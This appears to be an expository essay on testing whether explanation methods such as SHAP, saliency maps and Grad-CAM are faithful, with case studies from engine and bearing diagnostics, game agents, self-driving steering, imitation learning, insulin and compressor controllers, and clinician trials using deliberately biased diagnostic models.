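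Scores for individual readings can be misleading when a model responds to a trend. Suppose a model predicts $100-5(x_{\text{now}}-x_{\text{before}})$ remaining cycles from two temperature readings taken ten flights apart. If the temperature rose from 1 to 3 degrees, the prediction is 90. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives −15 to the current reading and +5 to the earlier one. The earlier reading only corrects the later one, like the floor sensor in the fault detector, so the +5 doesn't mean that the earlier heat protected the engine. A better explanation is that the 2-degree rise lowered the prediction by 10 cycles. An engineer can check this by raising both readings equally and confirming that the prediction stays at 90.

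### From a sensor to a failing part

The part nearest a high-scoring sensor is not always the faulty one, though the sensor's name can suggest it is. In Nguyen and colleagues' maps for the three FD001 engines closest to failure, sensors 2 and 4 were among those with the highest scores. According to the channel order in RDocumentation's *train_FD001*, these sensors measure temperatures at the outlets of the low-pressure compressor and the low-pressure turbine, but the only fault in FD001 is in the high-pressure compressor. The parts of an engine share the same airflow, so damage in one changes the readings at others. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly treat these maps as illustrations.

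A newer NASA data set records the simulated health of each engine part, so researchers can test what the sensors can identify. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, using readings from 13 sensors on 99 engines, averaged over the cruise phase of each flight. For each of five parts, they tried to estimate efficiency and airflow from every combination of three sensors, 286 in all.

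To pass, an estimate needed a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the true value. Its average also had to be at least 40% lower when the part was healthy and another part, on the engine's other shaft, was wearing out than when the part itself was wearing out. The efficiency and airflow estimates for the high-pressure compressor passed clearly, as did the efficiency estimate for the low-pressure turbine. Both estimates for the high-pressure turbine and the airflow estimate for the low-pressure turbine only just passed. No combination worked for the fan or the low-pressure compressor.

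Five of the six successful combinations included the sensor T30, which measures the temperature at the outlet of the high-pressure compressor, according to the PHM Society's *2021 Data Challenge* (2021). Together, those five combinations cover three parts, so a high attribution to T30 alone would be consistent with wear in the high-pressure compressor or in either turbine. Henry and colleagues never tested whether the successful combinations could distinguish between two parts on the same shaft, such as the high-pressure compressor and the high-pressure turbine.

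Fan damage may be hard to diagnose because the engine's controller holds the fan's speed steady at cruise and compensates for damage with extra fuel, so the effects appear in fuel flow and temperatures, which other faults also change. This explanation is untested. When Henry and colleagues left the engines with only fan damage out of the training data, the error on those engines was 19.6 cycles, compared with about 10 to 13 for other groups. The predicted remaining life stayed near its maximum while the true remaining life fell. Attribution methods could not have revealed the fault because the model had not detected it.

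Their own model first estimates the health of each part, then predicts remaining life from those estimates. They froze the health estimates before training the rest of the model, so that training for accurate life predictions could not change what the estimates meant. This made the predictions less accurate by about one to two cycles. The method also required knowing the true health of each part, which for real engines would mean taking many of them apart.

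A review cited in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) found that SHAP and feature importance are the most common explanation methods in industrial fault diagnosis. In factories, too, checks on the explanations are often informal. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (2026), Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, SHAP and other methods to images of metal defects and recordings of machine noise. They checked whether the explanations made physical sense but did not measure faithfulness.

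A check against physics has to test the explanation itself, and it is easy to get this wrong. In the thesis *Bridging the Gap*, Amin (2026) studied feed-water pumps at a power plant, where movement of a thrust bearing is a sign of wear. A linear model predicted the bearing's position from its previous position and the pump's flow and pressure. The previous position had the highest SHAP values. This makes sense for a forecast because a bearing usually stays close to its previous position, but it doesn't explain why the bearing moves.

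To validate the explanations, Amin summed the SHAP values for each record, coloured the record red if the sum was positive and green if it was negative, and compared the colours with ones based on standard laws of pump performance. They agreed 71.2% of the time. But a record's SHAP values always add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, however that total is divided among the inputs. The colours therefore depend only on the predictions, and the comparison did not test the explanations.

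The thesis also interprets a negative SHAP value for the previous position to mean that a higher position would lower the prediction. But Amin's summary plots showed that the output rises with that input. In a linear model with this relationship, a negative value means only that the reading was below average.

Bearings offer a better check, because their geometry predicts what a fault should look like. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an attribution map comes with no correct value to compare it with. A cracked bearing does have one. Each time a ball rolls over a crack in the fixed outer ring, it causes a small shock, and the shocks occur at a frequency of

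$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}\,f_{\text{shaft}}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

for *n* balls of diameter *d* whose centres lie on a circle of diameter *D*, if the balls press straight outwards. With 8 balls, a ratio *d/D* of 0.25 and a shaft turning 30 times a second, a crack in the outer ring produces 90 shocks a second. For a crack in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the frequency is 150.

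Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict this frequency as well as the type of fault, with an average error of about 6 Hz. A large gap between the predicted and calculated frequencies was a good sign of a wrong diagnosis, with AUCs of 0.970 and 0.871 on two data sets. The network's ordinary confidence score did better, at 0.983 and 0.969, but the gap still helped to find errors among the confident predictions. However, the same network produces both the frequency and the diagnosis. If it mistook an outer crack for an inner one, it might also predict 150 Hz, and the gap would not reveal the error.

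An engineer can avoid this by measuring the frequency of the shocks from the vibration signal. If the model diagnoses a cracked outer ring and the signal has a peak at 90 Hz, the engineer can slow the shaft from 30 to 20 turns a second. Shocks from the crack should then move to 60 Hz, whereas a resonance in the housing would stay at 90 Hz. This experiment changes the machine instead of the model's input, so it can support a claim about the bearing. Opening the bearing and finding the crack would confirm the diagnosis. If the vibration disappears after only that bearing is replaced, the engineer also knows that the bearing caused it.

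## Saliency maps for neural controllers in games and cars

When a network steers a car, every steering command changes what the camera records next, so an error that looks harmless in one frame can build up over many. By contrast, a model that predicts an engine's remaining life has no effect on the engine's next sensor reading.

Suppose a shadow makes a steering network move the car 2 cm to the right in every frame, while the network also corrects 10% of the car's distance from the lane's centre. The car drifts until it is 20 cm from the centre, where the correction is also 2 cm. If the network corrected only 1% of the distance, the car would drift 2 metres, into the next lane. The shadow's attribution is 2 cm per frame in both cases. To find out whether the shadow is dangerous, an engineer has to study the whole policy (the rule that links every possible input to an action) and how the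 car responds to it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between explaining an action, explaining its outcome, and explaining a prediction of that outcome. In the paper's example, a self-driving car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. A sign makes the car turn right at the first junction, but a left turn would have led there by an equally long route. The sign therefore explains the turn but not the length of the journey. The car ignores the distance on the sign, though an observer could use it to predict how long the journey will be. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier work that applied Shapley values to controllers often confused these kinds of explanation and never explained outcomes.

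The baseline is also harder to keep constant for a controller. Beechey and colleagues fill in missing inputs with values from the situations the policy leads to, so retraining a controller can change the baseline as well as the network. *ReShap* (2026) tries to describe a whole policy by fitting a readable model, such as a decision tree, to all the situations the controller encountered. The readable model may still be wrong in rare situations, which can be the dangerous ones.

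### Testing claims about game-playing agents

Video games are convenient for testing explanations of controllers because researchers can replay a situation with one thing changed. The players, called agents, are usually networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive a numerical reward when those actions turn out well.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers had used heat maps, or saliency maps, to explain such agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed. In all 46, researchers treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with more direct evidence. For one, this was more saliency maps from further runs of the game. For the other two, the researchers altered the picture and observed the agent's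 response.

Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would disprove that. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A testable claim would be that the map highlights the bricks because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel through the wall, and that the agent moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

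Atrey and colleagues tested such claims by changing the state of the game. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces pictures that the game could never show. The researchers instead used Toybox, a version of several Atari games built for experiments, to move bricks or enemies and have the game draw the new picture. Even then, a change can affect more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

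In Breakout, the highlighting evidently depended on where the tunnel was. It grew weaker when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and stronger when they moved them to the right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the wall moved.

But this experiment measured the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent might aim at tunnels everywhere even if the map highlights only some of them. The result shows that the original map was poor evidence of aiming, but it doesn't rule out aiming. A researcher could test for aiming by opening tunnels in different places and counting how often the ball goes through.

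Atrey and colleagues measured behaviour in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could in principle use the score to look up its next move. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000.

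The agent played worse, to varying degrees, usually because it died early. The highlighting of the score hardly changed, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.041 to 0.274). The map correctly marked the score as important, but it didn't show how much a false score would harm the agent's play. The experiment also doesn't show why the agent died. It may have lost its place in a memorised route, or the network may have reacted badly to an unfamiliar combination of score and board.

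Enemies in Amidar also seemed brighter on the maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to attend to nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues checked this on 1,000 frames and found little relation between brightness and distance. For one of the five enemies, the correlation was −0.275, so it tended to be brighter when it was closer. When the researchers moved that enemy nearer or farther themselves, the correlation was only −0.028, so distance probably did not cause the change in brightness.

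Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but don't explain its behaviour. They tested one type of agent in two games, so they can't say how often maps mislead, but they show that a convincing interpretation of a map can fail when tested. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for such agents as primarily exploratory.

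### Shifting the road in front of PilotNet

A test of a steering network gave a more favourable result. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) examined PilotNet, which NVIDIA trained on front-camera frames paired with a human driver's steering. The training images also included simulated views from a car that was off-centre or at an angle, paired with the steering that would bring it back.

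The saliency method for PilotNet starts at the last of the network's five convolutional layers. It averages that layer's feature maps, enlarges the result to the size of the layer below, and multiplies it cell by cell by the average of the lower layer's feature maps. It repeats this process down to the image, so a region is bright only if it was active at every level. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower parts of parked cars, and grass at the edge of the road. In one frame they also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, a type that the researchers believed was absent from the training data.

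These maps look sensible, but the method ignores the three layers that turn the feature maps into a steering command. Setting all the weights and constants in those layers to zero would make PilotNet always steer straight ahead, yet its saliency maps would stay the same. A map alone therefore can't show that the regions it highlights affect the steering.

Bojarski and colleagues tested whether steering depended on the highlighted regions. They divided each image into those regions, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the background. They shifted the highlighted regions, the background and the whole image sideways in turn, and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

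This experiment supports a claim about the model because it could have turned out differently. If the last three layers had relied on the buildings behind the road, shifting the background would have changed the steering more. Shifting also keeps the image closer to the training data than deletion does, since a sideways shift of the whole image resembles the view from an off-centre car, which PilotNet had seen in training. Moving only part of an image creates unnatural seams, but both partial shifts created them and only one had a large effect.

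The test would have been stronger if it had also shifted only random regions as large as the highlighted ones, because a 30-pixel margin can take in much of the road. The highlighted regions moved together, so the result doesn't show that the grass or the construction vehicle affected the steering on its own. A median over 200 images can hide a few in which the background mostly determined the steering, and those might be the ones in which the car would leave the road. The measurements came from single images, so they don't show how a change in one frame would affect the rest of a journey.

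The experiment by Bojarski and colleagues supports the modest claim that PilotNet's steering depends on the highlighted regions. It does not establish their further conclusion that PilotNet learned to recognise relevant objects on the road, because a network that responded to any strong edge near the road could have passed the same test. The Breakout hypothesis, by contrast, was about a concept that the agent had supposedly learned and the plan it followed. NVIDIA later changed PilotNet to output a path for the car instead of a steering angle, as *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes, so an explanation of the newer system also has to specify which part of the path it is about.

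### A brake light that seems to cause braking

PilotNet learned by imitation, and a network trained this way can depend on something that played no part in the driver's decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with camera images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on. It will match the recordings well but drive badly, because the light is an effect of braking.

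Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once in a minute, from frame 101 to frame 130. The brake light goes on and off one frame after the driver starts and stops braking, so it is on from frame 102 to frame 131. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in frames 101 and 131, so it is right in 99.7% of the 600 frames. On the road, a network that learned this rule would never start braking, because the light comes on only after braking starts. If a passenger pressed the brake once, the network would keep braking forever.

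A faithful heat map would highlight the light, and covering the light in a recorded frame would change the network's output. Both results would correctly describe the network, but neither would show why the driver braked. De Haan and colleagues point out that switching the light on or off and watching the driver would show that the light has no effect on the driver.

An engineer who saw the dashboard light highlighted would probably suspect a fault, but other versions of the problem are less obvious. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "inertia problem", in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A heat map that gave speed a high score would look reasonable.

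To show that the problem is real, de Haan and colleagues trained networks on five simulated tasks, including the game Pong, with and without information about the expert's previous action. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action was better at predicting the expert's moves in held-out recordings but worse at playing. They also reprint results from Dequan Wang's group, which trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, one with the car's past positions and one without.

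| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied a lot, but the pattern is what de Haan and colleagues would expect. The network with more information imitated better but drove worse, so an engineer who compared the two only on recordings would choose the worse driver.

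Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any selection of inputs, then find out by experiment which selection works best. They write the policy as

$$\pi_G(X)=f(X\odot G,\ G)$$

where *X* is the list of inputs and *G* is a list of ones and zeros. Multiplying the two lists hides every input with a zero. If the inputs are a pedestrian and the brake light, *G* = (1, 0) gives a policy that sees only the pedestrian. During training, *G* changes at random, so the network learns to imitate the expert with every selection.

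The experimenter then lets the network act with different selections of inputs and records the total reward from each run. With 30 inputs there are about a billion selections, too many to try, so De Haan and colleagues assume that each input raises or lowers the total reward by a fixed amount and estimate those amounts by linear regression. If an expert is available, the experimenter can instead ask what the expert would do in situations where the policies disagree most.

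On two simulated control tasks, the method identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number representing one feature of the scene. The method then removed the harm done by the extra information in two of the three games and reduced it in the third. Asking the expert worked on the control tasks but not in the games.

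The method would be harder to use on a road. Some selections hide the pedestrian from the network, so the experimenter would need a good simulator to test them safely. The reward also selects for inputs that help the network drive, which may not be the ones the human driver used. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in simpler artificial settings, where they planted the misleading input themselves.

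Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use neither rewards nor questions to an expert. They work out which inputs to hide by choosing the system's starting state, and they demonstrated this on two simple control systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concludes that, apart from the demanding option of repeatedly asking the expert, each version of the problem has needed its own fix, and none of these fixes has been shown to work on another version.

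### Insulin doses and air compressors

SHAP has become a common way to explain controllers of physical systems. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists its use for traffic lights and emergency control of power grids. For insulin delivery, *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) names lack of clinical trust as a key barrier, because patients and clinicians often can't tell why a learned controller chose a dose.

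In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a network to recommend insulin doses using eight weeks of data from each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. They report that glucose was within the target range 64.06% of the time, compared with 62.10% for a standard forecasting network. They then applied SHAP and LIME, but the plots explain the predicted glucose levels, not the recommended doses. Beechey and colleagues warn against confusing predictions with actions in this way. A doctor who wants to know why the controller chose 1.5 units instead of 1 needs an explanation that compares those two doses.

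Taku and colleagues use LIME to explain a case in which the insulin dose added 2.90 to the predicted glucose level, although insulin lowers glucose. They suggest that the insulin had not yet taken effect. Another possibility is that people take more insulin with large meals or when their glucose is already high, much as anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients in trouble. Taku and colleagues nevertheless propose turning the scores into advice. For example, the system might suggest taking insulin 15 to 20 minutes before a meal if carbohydrates have the highest score and little insulin is active. They do not report testing the explanations by intervention, such as by giving a simulated patient the same meal twice, with the insulin at different times, and comparing the glucose levels.

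Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) evaluated their controller's doses much more thoroughly in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. They trained the controller on records of 5,228 patients and compared its hourly doses with those that two senior endocrinologists recommended after seeing each patient's full record. For ten patients from the original database, the controller's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.9 units on average, compared with 1.97 units for the doses the patients actually received. For ten patients from other hospitals, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24 units respectively.

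The explanations received less scrutiny. SHAP gave high scores to recent glucose readings and signs of severe illness, such as mechanical ventilation. These scores fit clinical intuition, which Desman and colleagues took as a sign that the controller uses relevant information. This shows that the scores are plausible, but they report no intervention to test them. They trained 200 versions of the controller and chose the best, so they could also have checked whether SHAP ranked the inputs similarly in all of them.

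The controller and the clinicians disagreed most when glucose was near 140 mg/dL. In those cases at the original hospital, clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units and the controller recommended 1.8. A ranking of inputs over all patients doesn't explain that gap. It would be more useful to change one input in such a record, such as raising the latest glucose reading from 142 to 200, and report how the recommended dose changed.

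Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, ran tests of this kind on a controller for a factory's compressed air. The factory has three 30-kilowatt compressors and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The controller receives the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next few seconds, and the current level of each compressor. They trained it in a simulator based on two weeks of measurements. On one representative day of recorded demand, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller.

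The researchers calculated SHAP values for 120 randomly sampled states, with another 1,024 as the background, and average gradients for 800 random states. Both methods ranked pressure first in every set-up, usually followed by the nearest forecast. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, however, SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the nearest forecast, and the gradients ranked it below. The SHAP values explain the sum of the commands to all the compressors, so an input that raises one command by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3 has a SHAP value of zero, even though it shifts work from one compressor to the other.

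To test the controller more directly, Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast from zero to far above what the compressors could supply. At the lower pressures, the controller commanded more air as the forecast rose, and with several compressors its output rose in steps as it switched on another one. This intervention on the model's inputs supports the claim that the controller uses the forecast.

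They also calculated SHAP values for a controller after only five rounds of training. One compressor's level ranked first, which they call incorrect because it made little physical sense. But a badly trained controller may depend on the wrong input, in which case the ranking was faithful and revealed a fault in the controller.

Their tests hold the other inputs fixed, so they leave out the feedback. In the factory, running the compressors harder raises the pressure, which changes the next command. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) includes this kind of feedback when it tests a different type of controller. It makes small random changes to one layer's weights, simulates the whole system, and measures how much farther the system strays from its intended course. The test is meant to help choose which layer to adjust after a fault, but the same approach could test an explanation.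 For the compressors, an engineer could replace the demand forecast with a constant, simulate a full day, and compare the pressure and energy use with those of a normal day. If they hardly differed, the forecast would have had little effect on how the system ran that day, even if its SHAP value was high.

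## Clinicians shown a biased model with and without heat maps

A doctor can overrule a model's advice, and a heat map should make it easier to see when to do so. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using models they had deliberately biased. Unlike the anaesthetists' test of Prescience, their trial included a group that saw the predictions without explanations.

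The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged separately whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

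Two of the nine vignettes came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. Six included a model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. The model was standard in three of these and biased in the other three. The ninth vignette offered advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone, and did not tell either group which kind of model they were seeing.

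The website Syfrah reproduces the trial's registry entry, which describes three biases. One model always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always gave a high COPD score if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the standard model produced the scores for the other two diagnoses.

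Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgements were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.3% to 77.8%. The table shows how this changed.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, scores and heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
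| Biased model, scores and heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Without heat maps, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. These figures are averages over all three diagnoses, but the bias affected only one. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by about 34 percentage points.

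The heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval includes both slight further harm and the recovery of nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy, so the trial did not show whether the heat maps mitigated the harm, although Jabbour and colleagues conclude that they did not. Clinicians who saw the biased model with heat maps were still clearly less accurate than clinicians without AI, so the heat maps did not make the biased model safe.

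### What the heat maps showed

The heat maps showed the age bias very clearly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict age but presented to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. In the published example, its heat map highlights bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

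The filter was harder to detect. If it altered the whole X-ray, the shortcut was not confined to one region, so colouring a region could not reveal it. The main result combines the three biases, so it could hide a difference between them. For example, heat maps may have helped some clinicians notice the age bias but not the filter.

Clinicians saw a heat map only when the score was above 50, so they could not use it to spot a missed diagnosis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that learns to predict a lower risk of heart failure for women because doctors have underdiagnosed it in women. If such a model missed a woman's heart failure, the trial's display would have shown no heat map for that diagnosis.

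### Automation bias

People tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

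When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the mammogram, which is better evidence about the patient than any heat map. If they abandoned a correct reading of it, a heat map that highlights an odd area may not be enough to make a clinician reject a score.

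AI advice can improve average accuracy and still mislead people who would otherwise have been right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

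### Other explanations and other users

Jabbour and colleagues tested only Grad-CAM, and their participants had no training in recognising biased models. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to look for a bias. Better explanations or better-prepared users might give a different result. The study also used vignettes rather than real patients. A clinician at the bedside can examine the patient again or order another test, but may have less time to study a heat map.

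The most encouraging trial, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), used a classifier trained partly on dermatologists' annotations. The classifier predicted whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole, described a characteristic that supported the diagnosis, and marked the relevant region. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added, a statistically significant gain.

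The gain amounts to a little less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Everyone saw the images first with the prediction alone and then again with explanations, so the second look may have contributed to the gain. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors seldom remember medical images they have seen, but acknowledge that differences in attention between the two rounds could have affected the results. With a control group that saw the images twice without explanations, they could have measured the effect of the second look.

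In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, the dermatologists also agreed with the classifier slightly more often when they saw explanations (658 cases) than when they did not (644). Some of the gain may therefore have come from following a fairly accurate classifier more closely. If so, the same explanations could do harm when the classifier is wrong.

Adding a heat map made less difference for brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

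| Trial | Explanation | Gain over predictions alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Grad-CAM | 1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Grad-CAM | 2.3 |
| Neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad | 0.8 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Text and marked region | 2.8 |

All four gains were small and positive. The dermatologists' gain was the largest, but differences in users, cases and study design could account for that as easily as the type of explanation could.

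*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared types of explanation by showing physicians one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. A box around the finding together with a written report worked best, but 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false. With only two cases for each type, the ranking may partly reflect how difficult those cases were.

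*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep scoring, summarises two more favourable results. Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to image features than with ones based on typical examples. Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit, though Chanda and colleagues found no such link with experience.

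*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes the study that is the most direct evidence against a pessimistic reading. The researchers varied whether the system's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who saw explanations performed better overall than those who did not. However, overall performance combined accepting correct recommendations with rejecting wrong ones, so it could have improved even if explanations did not help clinicians reject wrong recommendations, which were the subject of Jabbour's trial.

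An explanation can also give the clinician something to check against the patient. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) had the AI retrieve other X-rays for the clinician to compare with the patient's. If the AI suggests pneumonia and the retrieved pneumonia images look nothing like the patient's X-ray, the clinician has a reason to doubt the suggestion. The method does not reveal what the model relied on, but clinicians can notice a mismatch without knowing that. Their accuracy on chest X-rays improved, especially among radiologists who were unsure of their own diagnosis.

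Future trials could borrow two ideas from recent experiments. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations of recommended insulin doses without telling the doctors. If doctors do equally well with shuffled and genuine explanations, the content of the explanations does not help them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis while an experimenter played the nurse, a more realistic setting than a vignette. Repeating Jabbour's comparison in such a setting, with and without an hour's training on biased models, would answer two of the objections to the original trial.

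### More trust in blood-cell predictions

Many studies ask experts whether they like or trust an explanation instead of measuring what they do with it. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026), Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues showed three pathologists 150 Grad-CAM maps, 50 each, from a system that sorts blood cells into nine types. In 86.7% of the evaluations, the pathologist said the map had increased their trust in the prediction.

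The pathologists gave this answer after the researchers showed them the true label, and 135 of the 150 predictions were correct. Learning that a prediction is correct could increase trust in it regardless of the heat map. Before they saw the label, the pathologists agreed in only 68% of the evaluations that the map increased their trust.

The same problem affects the 15 wrong predictions. Trust fell in nine of these cases, which the paper describes as the map correctly flagging the error, but the pathologists already knew the prediction was wrong. In the other six, trust stayed the same or rose. The paper also reports elsewhere that trust fell in only two of all 150 evaluations (1.3%), which conflicts with the figure of nine.

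Mehmood and colleagues did not compare the pathologists' diagnoses with and without heat maps, so nobody knows whether the extra trust led to better decisions. Their analysis of 3,205 test images suggests that errors would often come with a well-placed map. In 1.8% of the images, the map highlighted the right features but the prediction was wrong, and in 0.6% both the map and the prediction were wrong. The map was therefore well placed in about three-quarters of the errors, but this proportion is rough because the paper's counts of misplaced maps are inconsistent. The researchers say that agreement with experts cannot establish that Grad-CAM is faithful to the network.

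Experts do not always trust heat maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a model that diagnoses a group of muscle diseases, radiologists complained that the highlighting was too broad and sometimes in the wrong place. Five of the seven fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Such complaints are useful to a designer, but they test the model no better than the pathologists' approval did.

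Clinicians can also rely on AI advice that they say they doubt, as in earlier work by Gaube and colleagues that the sleep-scoring study cites. A trial therefore has to record clinicians' decisions. Few imaging studies involve clinicians at all. Of the 24 studies that Fahad and colleagues reviewed, only one evaluated explanations with clinicians.

### Validation or reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify decisions about individual patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes a similar view and cites Jabbour's trial in support.

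Chapagai and colleagues point out that in networks like their DenseNet, Grad-CAM only shows where in the image the evidence behind the score lies. The heat map is therefore not an independent check on the diagnosis, because a confident false diagnosis of pneumonia can come from strong evidence in the lungs, just as a correct one can.

Validation could have exposed the pneumonia model's bias before any clinician used it. Suppose a hospital tests the model on 1,000 patients. One hundred are 80 or older, and 30 of those have pneumonia. The model predicts pneumonia for all 100, so it is right for 30. If it is right for 810 of the 900 younger patients, its overall accuracy is 84%, which might look acceptable. Calculating accuracy separately by age would show 90% for younger patients and 30% for older ones.

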